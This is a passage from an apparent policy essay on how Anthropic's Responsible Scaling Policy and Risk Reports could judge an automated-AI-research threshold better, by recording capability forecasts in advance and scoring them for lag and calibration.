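One subjective method is to survey the staff who work with a model. They know its strengths and weaknesses better than most outsiders do, but the developers in METR's first trial also knew their work well and still misjudged how AI affected it. The staff also have a stake in the survey's result, because it could delay the release of their company's product. A survey would be more useful if the company kept the answers and compared them with what the model later did.

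Anthropic also revised its definition of the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and says that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, the company wouldn't consider the threshold crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress constant. The revisions may be improvements, but when two reports apply different definitions, readers can't tell whether the models changed or only the definition did. Applying both definitions in the first report after a change would avoid this problem.

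### Writing the prediction down first

People can learn what a model can do by reading a test result. To learn how good their own judgement is, they also need a record of their expectations, because hindsight bias can distort how they remember them.

Anthropic's 2025 policy included a step of this kind. At each full assessment, the company had to forecast informally how much the test results would improve by the next round through further training and better techniques. It hoped to make these forecasts reliable enough to use in judging risk. But the policy didn't require anyone to score them, and the July 2026 policy doesn't require a Risk Report to include such forecasts.

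The current policy requires Anthropic to review its own conduct in each Risk Report. The report must cover changes in the company's safety measures, past decisions to use certain models internally, and missed goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. GovAI's analysis of the policy, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, notes that the goals aren't hard commitments, though Anthropic says that missing them would reflect poorly on it. In April 2026 the company reported that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Publishing and grading these goals keeps score of work that Anthropic controls, but it doesn't test whether the company can predict what its models will be able to do.

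A recorded forecast would also make the threshold for automated research easier to apply. Part of the definition compares actual progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If nobody writes down the expected rate in advance, people can adjust it afterwards, even without meaning to, until the comparison gives the answer they prefer.

Such a record could reveal within a year that a team's predictions lag behind its results. In the model of partial updating, a team that tests every three months and closes half of the gap each time will predict results that are on average 1.5 doublings too low. With noise of one doubling per test, the average shortfall over four rounds has a standard error of about 0.4 doublings, so four rounds would be enough to detect the lag. The team could then add 1.5 doublings to its next forecast. This correction works only while growth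 is steady, so the team would have to keep checking it.

Checking whether the team's probabilities are well calibrated would take longer. If twice a year the team estimated a new model's chance of passing each of 40 tasks, it would make 80 judgements in a year, close to the 84 needed for a fair chance of detecting a 10-point error at one level of confidence. But the judgements would be spread over many levels. A single unexpected advance could also change the outcome on most of the tasks, so the 80 judgements would provide much less evidence than 80 independent ones.

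The most valuable predictions would come from the people who decide whether to release a model, because their errors can do the most damage. They would have to record their forecasts before early results circulated inside the company. Otherwise, the forecasts would mostly repeat what they had heard from colleagues.
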